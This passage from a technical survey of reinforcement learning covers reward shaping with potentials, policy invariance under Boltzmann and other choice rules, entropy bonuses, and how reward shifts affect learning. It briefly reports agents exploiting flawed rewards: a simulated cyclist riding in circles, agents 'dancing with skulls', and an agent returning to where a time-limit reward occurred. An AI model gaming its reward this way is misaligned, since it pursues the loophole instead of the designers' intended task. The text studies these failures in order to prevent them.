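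The guarantee is useful to a designer who doesn't know the environment's transitions and so can't check whether a bonus is harmless. Klassen gives an example of a harmful bonus, with four positions in a row that lead to a goal and no discounting. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The agent gains 1 every time it steps forward and back, and it can do this forever. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

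Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions also add 3 for each step forward, but subtract 3 for each step back. Going one step forward and one step back then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with the original rewards.

### Constant potentials and the end of an episode

Adding the same constant c to every reward is the special case of potential-based shaping in which every state has the potential c/(γ − 1), because a constant potential k adds γk − k = (γ − 1)k to every reward.

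In a task that ends after T steps, the added terms sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The term γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer vanishes, and it depends on when and where the episode ends, which the agent may be able to control. Suppose A again has a "quit" action that gives a reward of 0 and ends the task, and the potentials are 0 in A, 2 in B and 8 in the terminal state. Quitting then gives a return of 0 + 0.5 × 8 − 0 = 4, which is more than the 3 from going to B. If the terminal state's potential is 0 instead, quitting gives a return of 0, as it did originally.

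The surplus would disappear if the agent kept receiving shaping rewards after the episode ended. Each further step in an absorbing state with potential 8 would add 0.5 × 8 − 8 = −4, and the discounted sum of these rewards is −8, which cancels the potential. But the agent doesn't receive these rewards if the episode stops, so the potential must be zero in every terminal state. Müller and Kudenko (2026) credit this condition to Marek Grześ (2017) in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*.

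The uniform shift of −4 that made quitting the best action in A violates this condition because it corresponds to a potential of 8 in every state, including the terminal state. Setting the terminal potential to zero changes the reward for quitting to −8 and makes "go" better than quitting by the original margin.

A nonzero terminal potential is harmless if there is no discounting and every policy eventually reaches the same terminal state, because that state's potential then adds the same amount to every return. If episodes can end in different terminal states with different potentials, the agent may choose the wrong one even without discounting.

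Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode makes the final step less rewarding, because the agent loses the potential it had built up. Müller and Kudenko use a model that interprets images and text to judge which of two images shows a robot closer to completing its task, and turn these judgements into a potential between 0 and 0.9. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the final step still has a reward of at least 0.1 after the lost potential is subtracted. Wrong judgements can slow learning, but they do not change which policies are optimal.

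### Potentials that change over time

A designer may want to improve the potential while the agent is learning. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko (2012) showed that the guarantee still holds if the potential depends on time t as well as on the state. The added term becomes

F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The terms still cancel, because the potential the agent gains on arriving in s′ at time t′ is the same one it loses at the next step. Every action value in the current state falls by Φ(s,t).

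The cancellation fails if the potential changes between these two uses. Suppose Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2 when the agent moves to B, so "go" gives a reward of 1. If the designer then raises Φ(B) to 6 before the agent's next step, the value of being in B is 6 − 6 = 0, and going to B was worth only 1 in total. An agent that learns from stored experience can have a similar mismatch if its memory contains rewards calculated with an old potential. Müller and Kudenko therefore recalculate all stored rewards whenever they update the potential.

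In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current estimate of V, multiplied by a number η, as the potential. The potential changes between training updates but not from one time step to the next within the task. For an agent that stores its values in a table, they prove convergence when η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). This upper limit is 1/3 in the running example. With η = 0.25, the potential settles at one fifth of the original optimal values, 0.6 in A and 1.2 in B, and "go" is still worth 0.5 more than "stay".

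The team also tested the method with neural networks on 40 Atari games, where an η of about 2 gave the best overall results. For γ = 0.99, the proof covers positive values of η only up to about 0.005, so only experiments support much larger values.

### When the added term depends on the action

Advice is often about actions, such as "turn right here", and a potential that depends only on the state cannot express it directly. In 2003 Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended potentials to pairs of states and actions. The added term becomes γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The intermediate terms in the sum cancel as before, leaving −Φ(s,a), so the values of different actions in the same state can change by different amounts.

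If Φ(A,go) = 2 in the running example and all other potentials are zero, the value of "go" falls from 3 to 1. The agent now stays in A, because staying forever is worth 2. To recover the original policy, the agent must add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

Even in this form, advice can cancel out. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. Without discounting, if the action leads from the first state to the second and the agent then repeats it, the added term for the first step is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent receives no encouragement for that step.

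Their solution, published in 2015, was to let the expert specify any reward R†(s,a) and have the agent construct a suitable potential. While it learns its ordinary action values, the agent also learns a second value function Φ(s,a), using −R† as the reward. It uses the latest estimates of Φ to calculate the shaping term. Once Φ has converged, its Bellman equation is

Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′,a′)]

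which rearranges to

γE[Φ(s′,a′)] − Φ(s,a) = R†(s,a)

The shaping term therefore equals the expert's reward on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues also argued that the shaping terms cancel, leaving only −Φ₀(s,a), where Φ₀ is the initial potential. If Φ starts at zero, the agent would then have nothing to add back, and any advice would be safe.

These two conclusions are incompatible. If the shaping term equals R† on average, the agent maximises the original reward plus R†, and an arbitrary extra reward can change the best policy. For example, an extra reward of 1 for staying in A is enough to keep the agent there.

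*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, 2020) identified the mistake in the derivation. An agent choosing an action at time t compares returns from time t onwards, so the term left in the sum is the negative of the current potential, −Φₜ(s,a). The initial potential is the right correction only for the first state and action the agent visits.

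In the running example, suppose the expert gives a reward of 1 for staying in A and 0 otherwise, and the agent currently stays whenever it is in A. The second value function converges to Φ(A,stay) = −1/(1 − 0.5) = −2 and Φ(A,go) = 0. The original action values for this policy are 2 for "stay" and 3 for "go", so the shaped values are 4 and 3. An agent that adds back the initial potential of zero compares 4 with 3 and continues to stay, while an agent that adds back the current potential compares 2 with 3 and goes.

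The 2015 experiments did not reveal the problem because the advice in them was good. In a 20 × 20 grid, for instance, the expert rewarded moves to the right and down, which led to the goal, and the agent learned faster than without advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice in a 2 × 2 grid, where the task gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and the expert gave 1 for moving away from it. Over 50 runs, the corrected version converged to the optimal policy, but the 2015 method did not, and more exploration at the start did not help.

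But the correction removed the benefit of good advice. When advice is positive, Φ becomes more negative during training, so the amount the agent adds back is more negative than the earlier potentials that shaped its rewards. This discourages the actions the expert recommended. In the 2 × 2 grid, the corrected agent learned more slowly with good advice than with none.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed leaving the rewards unchanged and biasing the choice of action. Their method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes, after which the advice has no direct influence. PIES found the optimal policy in the 2 × 2 grid despite bad advice, and good advice sped up learning there, in the larger grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The team tuned the number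 of episodes separately for good and bad advice (50 and 5 in the 2 × 2 grid), but a designer may not know in advance how good the advice is.

### Shaping that keeps the best actions best

A transformation preserves the optimal policies if, in each state, the best actions remain tied for best and all the others remain worse, even if their values change by different amounts. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this weaker condition in a method called ADOPS, which starts from any bonus F and corrects it only when it would change which actions are best.

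The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task's rewards and for the bonuses. For each action, it adds the task advantage to the bonus advantage, F + γV_bonus(s′) − V_bonus(s). If the task advantage is negative but the sum is zero or positive, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the sum is just below zero. If the task advantage is zero or positive but the sum is negative, ADOPS raises the bonus until the sum is zero. Otherwise, it leaves the bonus unchanged.

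In the running example, suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.3 for staying in A but follows the best policy, so it never collects the bonus. The task advantage of "stay" is −0.5, and adding the bonus gives −0.2, so ADOPS makes no correction. The value of "stay" rises to 2.8 while the value of "go" remains at 3. A potential that depends only on the state could not produce this change. With a bonus of 1, the sum would be 0.5, so ADOPS would reduce the bonus to just under 0.5, making "stay" worth just under 3.

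The ideal version needs the optimal values, which a learning agent does not have, so the practical version uses the values of the current policy. This version's guarantee depends on an additional assumption. When ADOPS raises the sum for a better action to exactly zero, that action only ties with the agent's current behaviour, so the agent has no immediate reason to switch. Forbes and colleagues therefore assume that training will not settle on a policy if changing one action in one state gives a policy that is strictly better under any mixture of the two. The proof also assumes that the value estimates are accurate, and extending it to neural networks requires their estimates to converge with a bounded error.

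The experiments used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for exploring. The baseline was random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. RND can change the optimal policy, and in this game it leads agents to seek out danger, a behavior known as "dancing with skulls".

Earlier methods that preserve the optimal policy did worse than plain RND. One of them, PBIM, cancels all of an episode's bonuses at the last step. To offset a bonus from the start of an episode, the final penalty must be 1/γ^(N−1) times as large as the bonus, where N is the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, this factor is about 23,000. The agent never scored a point with PBIM, although each of the method's two versions had only one run. GRM, which cancels each bonus after a delay, worked best with a delay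 of one step, but both versions scored significantly below RND over 10 runs each (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031). PIES, adapted to reduce the exploration bonus to zero by the middle of training, did well at first and then deteriorated as the bonus approached zero. It finished below RND, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

All three versions of ADOPS had a higher average final score than RND over 20 runs each, and all three scored significantly higher than PIES (p < 0.0001). Only ADOPES was significantly better than RND (p = 0.038). It starts with the unmodified bonus and phases in the correction during training, because the value estimates are poor at first. A p-value of 0.038 is modest evidence of an improvement over RND, since three versions were compared with the same baseline in a single game. The scores also cannot confirm that ADOPS preserves the optimal policy, because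 none of the agents is known to have reached optimal play.

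## What Boltzmann sampling preserves and what it changes

Potential shaping lowers every action value in a state by the same amount, so a Boltzmann agent's action probabilities stay the same. Conversely, if two sets of action values give the same Boltzmann policy at the same β, they differ only by a constant in each state.

To prove the first direction, suppose that Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + g(s), where g(s) depends on the state but not on the action. Each weight in the Boltzmann formula becomes

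exp(βQ′(s,a)) = exp(βg(s)) × exp(βQ(s,a))

The factor exp(βg(s)) multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator, so it cancels.

For the other direction, divide the probabilities of two actions a and b in the same state. They have the same denominator, so only the weights remain, and taking logarithms gives the log-odds:

log [π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = β[Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]

If Q and Q′ give the same policy, the left side is the same for both. The value differences are therefore equal too, which means that

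Q′(s,a) − Q(s,a) = Q′(s,b) − Q(s,b)

The values of a and b have changed by the same amount. This holds for every pair of actions in the state, so every action's value there has changed by the same number g(s). No step of the proof involves actions from different states, so g can differ between states.

Skalse and colleagues prove the same property for the softmax function in general and use it to work out which reward functions yield the same policy. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, add that every distribution with only positive probabilities is the softmax of some set of values. For a policy π, one such set is Q(s,a) = log π(a|s)/β. A single table of choice probabilities cannot show that an agent uses Boltzmann sampling, because some set of values would fit any table without zeros.

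An observer who knows β and knows that the agent applies this rule to optimal action values can compute every advantage from the policy. The most probable action in each state has an advantage of zero, and any other action has an advantage of log(p/p_max)/β, where p is its probability and p_max is the highest probability in that state. In the running example with β = 1, this gives log(0.378/0.622) = −0.5 for "stay" in A and log(0.011/0.989) = −4.5 for "back" in B. The policy contains no information about the state values of 3 and 6.

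### Scale and temperature

The log-odds depend on β and the value difference only through their product. In state A, the log-odds of "go" against "stay" are 0.5, which fits a value difference of 0.5 with β = 1, a difference of 1 with β = 0.5, or a difference of 5 with β = 0.1.

Adding 2 to both action values in A gives 4.5 and 5, and the probability of "go" remains 0.622. Doubling the original values gives 5 and 6, which raises the probability to 0.731, and halving β brings it back to 0.622. Squaring the original values gives 6.25 and 9, so the gap grows to 2.75 and the probability rises to 0.940.

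A lower β can undo the squaring in one state but not in both. Undoing it in A requires β = 0.5/2.75 = 0.182. In B, where the squared values are 36 and 2.25, the agent would then stay with probability 0.998 instead of 0.989. The log-odds in B were originally nine times those in A, and squaring changes this ratio. If β is the same in every state, an observer can therefore learn the relative sizes of value differences, even between states, without learning their absolute size.

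Pitis concludes that a claim about the right temperature is meaningless unless the scale of the rewards is fixed. This applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements and penalise it for moving away from a reference policy π₀. The resulting policy is proportional to π₀(a) exp(βQ(a)), where 1/β is the weight of the penalty. Doubling the learned reward has the same effect as halving this weight. The policy depends only on the ratio of the two, so tuning both separately is redundant.

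The reference policy changes the action probabilities. If π₀ chooses "go" in A with probability 0.2, the weights are 0.2 × 20.1 for "go" and 0.8 × 12.2 for "stay", so the agent goes with probability 0.292. Adding a constant to both values still leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both weights by the same factor, which cancels as before.

### Boltzmann choice as a noisy comparison

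An agent can choose actions with Boltzmann probabilities without calculating the probabilities. It adds an independent random error to each action value and takes the action with the highest total. Gao and Pavel's condition for this to match Boltzmann sampling is that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The spread of the errors is proportional to 1/β. With β = 1, their standard deviation is about 1.28, much larger than the gap of 0.5 in A, so "stay" often has the highest total.

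Econometricians use similar models of choice, with various kinds of random error. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 3 Static Discrete Choice Models*, the choice probabilities stay the same if we add a constant to every option's utility or multiply every utility by a positive number. The second claim holds if we multiply the random errors as well as the utilities. Doubling both is equivalent to doubling the action values and halving β. Doubling the action values alone makes the errors relatively smaller, which is why the probability rose from 0.622 to 0.731.

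### Greedy choice and changes that preserve order

A greedy agent makes the same choices after any change to the values that keeps the same best actions in each state. In state A, it still chooses to go if the values are shifted, doubled or squared. The change could even reverse the order of the worse actions, since the agent never takes them.

This makes greedy choice insensitive to some large changes and very sensitive to some small ones. If an error lowers the stored value of "go" by 0.51, the greedy probability of going falls from 1 to 0, while the Boltzmann probability falls from 0.622 to just under 0.5. Gao and Pavel cite a general bound, which at β = 1 means that the probabilities of two actions can differ by at most half the difference between their values. In A, the limit is 0.25 and the actual difference is 0.245.

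Squaring preserved the order in A only because both values were positive. If a designer first subtracts 4 from each, which alone would not change the policy, the values become −1.5 and −1. Their squares are 2.25 and 1, so a greedy agent now stays.

Applying an order-preserving change to a greedy agent's action values at the moment of choice doesn't affect which action it picks, but applying one to its rewards can. For example, replacing every reward with its square root turns 0, 1 and 3 into 0, 1 and 1.73, which keeps their order. But staying in B forever is now worth 1.73/(1 − 0.5) = 3.46, which makes "go" worth 1.73 in A, while staying in A forever is still worth 2. "Stay" becomes the best action in A, and a Boltzmann agent's probability of going falls to 0.433.

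Taking square roots of stored state values can also change the agent's choice. The square roots are 1.73 for A and 2.45 for B. An agent that looks one step ahead then calculates 1 + 0.5 × 1.73 = 1.87 for "stay" and 0.5 × 2.45 = 1.22 for "go", so it chooses "stay". An agent that compares the square roots of its action values directly still chooses "go".

### Other rules of choice

An epsilon-greedy agent makes the greedy choice with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly from all the actions. With ε = 0.1, it goes from A with probability 0.95 and stays in B with the same probability, although the gap between action values is nine times as large in B. The probabilities depend only on which action is best, so any change that preserves the greedy choice also preserves them.

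Another rule, the simplest form of the ratio rule associated with the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, chooses each action with probability proportional to its value. In A the probability of "go" is 3/(3 + 2.5) = 0.545. Doubling both values leaves this probability unchanged because the factor of 2 cancels, but adding 2 to both changes it to 5/(5 + 4.5) = 0.526, and adding a very large constant would push it towards 0.5. The rule needs positive values on what Stevens called a ratio scale, which has a meaningful zero.

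If the values in the ratio rule are exp(βQ) instead of Q, the rule becomes Boltzmann sampling. Adding a constant to Q multiplies every exp(βQ) by the same factor, which doesn't affect the ratio rule. Two researchers who both use the ratio rule can therefore disagree about whether constants matter because they call different quantities the value.

The difference also limits what Wiewiora's result about potential shaping and initial action values implies for behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the two learners behave identically only if adding a constant to every action value in a state does not affect how they choose actions. An agent that chooses actions in proportion to their values does not meet this condition. Shaping with a potential of 2 in B lowers the value of "back" to −0.5, for which the proportional rule gives no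 valid probability.

A designer can make softmax choice insensitive to scale by dividing the action values in each state by their range, the highest value minus the lowest. Both shifts and positive scaling then cancel. In a state with two actions, the normalised gap is always 1, so with β = 1 the better action has probability 0.731 whether it is better by 0.5 or by 4.5. The agent therefore no longer avoids serious mistakes more reliably than minor ones. Adding a bad action can also change the odds between the existing actions. If A had a third action worth 0, the range would grow to 3 and the odds of "go" against "stay" would fall from 2.72 to 1.18.

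Using one range for the whole table of action values preserves the comparison between states but makes the rule sensitive to state-dependent shifts. In the running example, the range is 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, which gives "go" a probability of 0.528 in A. Adding 10 to both values in A widens the range to 11.5 and lowers this probability to 0.511.

Many rules share Boltzmann sampling's invariance to shifts. Gao and Pavel describe a family of rules in which the agent chooses its probabilities to maximise their average value minus a penalty that depends only on the probabilities. Since the probabilities sum to 1, a constant added to every action value adds the same amount to every candidate's score. Boltzmann sampling is the case in which the penalty is minus the entropy, divided by β. Entropy measures the randomness of a choice:

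H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

It is zero when one action is certain and log n when n actions are equally likely.

Replacing the entropy with 1 − Σₐ π(a)² gives a rule called sparsemax. In A with β = 1, sparsemax chooses "go" with probability 0.625, almost the same probability as under Boltzmann sampling. In B it chooses "stay" with probability 1. It would do so for any gap of 2 or more, so its behaviour in B shows only that "back" is worse by at least 2.

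If an agent chooses using a fixed threshold, both shifting and scaling the values can change its choice. Suppose an agent stays if the value of "stay" is at least 2.8, and otherwise goes. The value is originally 2.5, so the agent goes. Adding 2 raises the value to 4.5, and doubling raises it to 5, so in either case the agent stays.

The table shows the probability of "go" in A under each rule. Boltzmann sampling, sparsemax and the range-normalised rule all use β = 1.

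| Rule | Original (2.5 and 3) | Add 2 to both | Double both | Square both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Boltzmann | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.940 |
| Sparsemax | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Proportional to value | 0.545 | 0.526 | 0.545 | 0.590 |
| Softmax divided by the state's range | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
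| Threshold of 2.8, "stay" first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Squaring the values leaves the range-normalised rule's probabilities unchanged here only because A has two actions. With three or more, squaring would usually change where the middle values lie within the range.

### When the values include an entropy bonus

The maximal causal entropy policy replaces optimal action values with soft ones, which reward the agent for the randomness of its later choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as the expected value of

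Σₜ γᵗ [rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ))]

The weight α is 1/β.

In the running example with β = 1, the soft values in A are 2.80 for "stay" and 3.01 for "go". "Stay" gains more than "go" because it leads back to A, where the bonus is larger than in B. The gap narrows from 0.5 to 0.21, so the agent chooses "go" with probability only 0.553.

Soft values shift in the same way as ordinary ones. Adding c to every reward raises them all by c/(1 − γ), and Skalse and colleagues show that potential shaping lowers every soft action value in state s by Φ(s), so neither change affects the policy.

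Scaling is more complicated, because doubling the rewards is no longer the same as doubling the finished action values.

| Change | P("go") from optimal values | P("go") from soft values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | 0.553 |
| Add 1 to every reward | 0.622 | 0.553 |
| Double the finished action values | 0.731 | 0.604 |
| Double every reward | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| Double every reward and halve β | 0.622 | 0.553 |

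With two actions and β = 1, the entropy bonus is at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 per step, however large the rewards are. Doubling the rewards therefore makes the bonus matter less in the new soft values, and the agent gives up less reward for randomness. By contrast, doubling soft values that have already been computed also doubles the bonus they contain. Halving β while doubling the rewards doubles the weight of the bonus, which restores the original policy.

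The reward scale is therefore a practical setting in this kind of learning. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) explains that the ratio of α to the reward scale determines how much the agent explores. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus, tested different reward scales on a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and performed badly. The best scale differed between tasks, and the team found that it was the only setting they needed to tune.

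Pitis shows that raising β, or equivalently scaling up the rewards, never lowers the return that the maximal causal entropy policy earns in the original rewards. In the running example, the expected return from A is 2.66 with β = 1 and 2.82 with β = 2, compared with 3 for the best policy. This result applies to finished policies. During training, a higher β can reduce exploration, and an agent that explores too little may never find the better action.

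The entropy bonus also raises the value of states with more options, even when the rewards are equal. Suppose one action leads to the goal by a single route and another leads there by four, all with the same total reward and no discounting. Boltzmann sampling from optimal values gives each action probability 0.5. The maximal causal entropy policy makes all five routes equally likely, so it chooses the second action with probability 0.8 for any β. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows this contrast in a small decision tree, using a policy that weights whole trajectories by their rewards. Even as the temperature approaches zero, that policy favours actions that begin more of the optimal trajectories.

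In tasks that can end, the entropy bonus acts like a small reward for continuing. For example, in a task with a single state and γ = 0.5, where the actions "continue" and "quit" both give zero reward, Boltzmann sampling from optimal values chooses each action half the time. An agent with soft values continues with probability 0.618, because continuing lets it collect another entropy bonus.

Reward scale can even determine whether soft values exist, if the discount factor differs between actions. In an example from Pitis, a "safe" action gives a reward of 10 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while a "risky" action gives a reward of −25 and multiplies later rewards by 2, as an investment might. The optimal policy always takes the safe action and has a value of 20. But a soft agent sometimes takes the risky action, and below β ≈ 0.38 its Bellman equation has no finite solution. Halving both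 rewards would double this threshold. Pitis rules out such cases by also assuming that the far future stops mattering under every policy.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't preserve the optimal policy in this example either. Adding 2 to both rewards makes playing safe forever worth 24, but taking the risky action once and then playing safe is worth −23 + 2 × 24 = 25. The formula c/(1 − γ) requires all actions to have the same discount factor.

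### Deriving the exponential form

Shift invariance alone cannot explain why an agent should use exponentials, because many other rules are also unaffected by shifts. Pitis (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026) derives the exponential rule using the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In its familiar form, this principle requires that the relative probability of two actions not depend on which other actions are available.

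Epsilon-greedy choice violates the principle that the odds between two actions don't depend on which other actions are available. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the odds of "go" against "stay" are 0.95 to 0.05, or 19. Adding a third, worse action changes the probabilities to 0.933 and 0.033, and the odds rise to 28. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a plausible value for each action and takes the highest, can also violate the principle. Pitis describes an action worth 2 or 5 and another worth 0 or 4, with every combination equally likely. The agent chooses the first in three of the four combinations, so the odds are 3. If there is also an action worth 3, the agent chooses the first in two combinations and the second in one, so the odds fall to 2.

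The derivation uses a stronger version of the principle, in which the odds of a against b must be a fixed function ψ of the difference Q(a) − Q(b). For three actions, the odds of a against c equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c. Writing d₁ and d₂ for the two successive value differences, this means

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

If a gap of 0.5 gives odds of 1.65, a gap of 1 must give odds of 1.65², or about 2.72. Pitis also assumes that better actions have higher probability, which leaves only the solutions ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β positive.

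Invariance to shifts is therefore one of the assumptions of the derivation. Luce's original axiom does not require it. Choosing in proportion to value satisfies that axiom, since the odds of 3 to 2.5 stay the same whatever else is available. Pitis justifies the stronger version of the axiom by assuming von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, whose utility scale has an arbitrary zero. The scale's unit is also arbitrary, and no axiom determines β, which must change with the unit to keep the behaviour the same.

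A second set of assumptions produces the entropy bonus. Pitis requires that improving an option never lowers the value of having a choice, and that the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed. Under the soft formula, this relationship is

π(a) = 1 − exp(−β × loss from removing a)

For example, with β = 1 and action values of 2.5 for "stay" and 3 for "go", the soft value of the choice is 3.474. Removing "go" leaves 2.5, a loss of 0.974, so the formula gives "go" a probability of 0.622. The average action value under the Boltzmann policy is 2.81. Removing "stay" would raise it to 3, so by this measure the extra option makes the agent worse off.

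The bonus appears to conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of independence, under which a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes. Pitis avoids the conflict by applying that axiom only to chance events in the environment and to lotteries over deterministic plans, and treating the agent's own random choices separately. The theorem also assumes that the Bellman equation still holds when the next state involves such a choice, that all discount factors are below 1, and that there are at least three actions. Pitis acknowledges that the assumption linking probability to lost value is strong, that the result depends heavily on it, and that the axioms do not explain why being able to choose is valuable.

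The running example has only two actions in each state, so it does not meet the three-action requirement. With two actions, any increasing function of the value difference satisfies the stronger version of the principle. For example, an agent that compares the two actions with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1 goes from A with probability 0.691. State-dependent shifts also leave this agent's policy unchanged, but the policy differs in A from a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, and no single β would reproduce its choice probabilities for every value difference.

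The principle is least convincing when actions are near-duplicates. Suppose a designer splits "stay" in A into two actions with different names and the same effect. The values don't change, but Boltzmann sampling now gives "stay" two weights of 12.2 each, against 20.1 for "go", and the probability of going falls from 0.622 to 0.452. Pitis describes a language model choosing between 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The paraphrases together get about 91% of the probability.

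One remedy is nested logit, developed in economics by Daniel McFadden, which groups similar actions and uses a lower inverse temperature between groups than within them. With inverse temperatures of 10 within groups and 1 between them, the probability of going in the split version of A is 0.606, close to the original 0.622. Adding a constant to every action value still doesn't change the probabilities.

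## Why a harmless constant can still affect learning

The results so far show that once an agent has the correct values, adding certain constants doesn't change its policy. An agent that is still learning has only estimates, which it updates as it observes rewards. A constant can make the starting estimates too high or too low, add noise to the updates, or make small differences in value harder to learn. It can therefore affect how long the agent takes to find the right policy, or whether it finds it in the time available.

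### Initial action values

Q-learning is an algorithm that stores a table of action values and corrects one entry after each step. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s′, it computes

error = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

and adds α times this error to Q(s,a), where α is the learning rate.

Suppose a greedy Q-learner starts in state A of the running example with every entry at 0 and α = 0.5, and breaks ties by choosing "stay". It stays, receives a reward of 1 and raises Q(A,stay) to 0.5. Q(A,go) is still 0, so the agent keeps staying and never discovers that going is better.

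If we subtract 2 from every reward, the optimal policy doesn't change, but staying in A now gives −1, so Q(A,stay) falls to −0.5. "Go" then has the higher value, so the agent goes to B. It stays there and receives 1, which raises Q(B,stay) to 0.5, so it remains in B, which is optimal.

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that potential shaping has the same effect on a Q-learner as a different starting table. The proof compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts from a table Q₀(s,a). The other receives only the original rewards and starts from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). Both learn from the same sequence of experiences. Suppose that up to some point they have changed each entry by the same amount D(s,a), which is certainly true at the start, when D is zero everywhere. On the next experience, the shaped learner's error is

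r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ [Q₀(s′,a′) + D(s′,a′)] − Q₀(s,a) − D(s,a)

and the other learner's error is

r + γ maxₐ′ [Q₀(s′,a′) + Φ(s′) + D(s′,a′)] − Q₀(s,a) − Φ(s) − D(s,a)

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, it can move outside the maximum, so the two errors are equal. Both learners therefore change their tables by the same amount. The same argument applies at each later step, so the tables always differ by Φ(s).

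The learners also behave the same under any action-selection rule whose choices don't change when the same constant is added to all the action values in a state, such as greedy, epsilon-greedy or Boltzmann selection. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based.

Since a uniform reward shift is a case of potential shaping, subtracting 2 from every reward in the example is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and starting every entry at 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4. Both actions in A are worth less than 4, so the estimate for whichever one the agent tries first falls, and the agent then tries the other. But "stay" in B is worth 6, which is above the starting value, and the agent found it partly because of the rule for ties. Subtracting 4 is equivalent to starting at 8, which is above every correct value, so the agent would try all four actions.

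Wiewiora cites a 1996 result by Koenig and Simmons about how long an agent takes to reach a goal for the first time. If the initial values are too low, this time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic initial values in a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially.

### Shifting rewards for neural networks

In *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL* (2022), Sun, Han and colleagues applied the same idea to neural networks, whose initial outputs are usually close to zero. A negative shift lowers the correct values, so the network's estimates for unfamiliar actions are too high and the agent explores them. A positive shift makes those estimates too low, so the agent keeps to actions that have already worked well.

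In offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot test its guesses, so caution is useful. Sun and colleagues added constants to the recorded rewards for two existing offline algorithms. Over 10 runs per setting, positive constants improved the results and negative constants made them worse.

Negative shifts helped in tasks that needed exploration. The team found that subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved the performance of DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on four navigation tasks and a task of driving a car out of a valley. The exploration bonus RND made DQN worse in its original form, since a bonus that is never negative acts partly like a positive shift. Subtracting 1 or 1.5 from the bonus made it helpful. Because these tasks end when the agent reaches the goal, the negative constant also acts as a penalty for each step, which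 may account for some of the improvement.

Müller and Kudenko, in their 2025 paper, looked at how the starting values interact with a potential. If every entry starts at the same number Q_init, the error on the first update is

r′ − (1 − γ)Q_init

where r′ is the shaped reward. Trying an action for the first time therefore makes it more attractive only if its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q_init.

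Even an ideal potential can fail this test. If the potential equals the optimal values, the shaped rewards in A are −0.5 for "stay" and 0 for "go". If every entry starts at −2, the threshold is −1. A greedy agent that tries "stay" first raises that action's value and keeps choosing it. Adding 2 to the potential in both states lowers all the rewards by 1, so "stay" gives −1.5. Its value falls after the first try, and the agent switches to "go".

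Müller and Kudenko tested this correction in a grid where the agent received 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with a potential based on the distance to the goal. They started the action values at −1, 0 or 1. In each case, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When they changed the reward to −1 per step, the matching shift worked quickly in some of the five runs and failed in others. The shifted potential was strongly negative and had to return to zero at the end of every episode, even one stopped by the time limit. The agent therefore received a large reward when time ran out before it reached the goal, and in some runs it learned to return to the place where that had happened.

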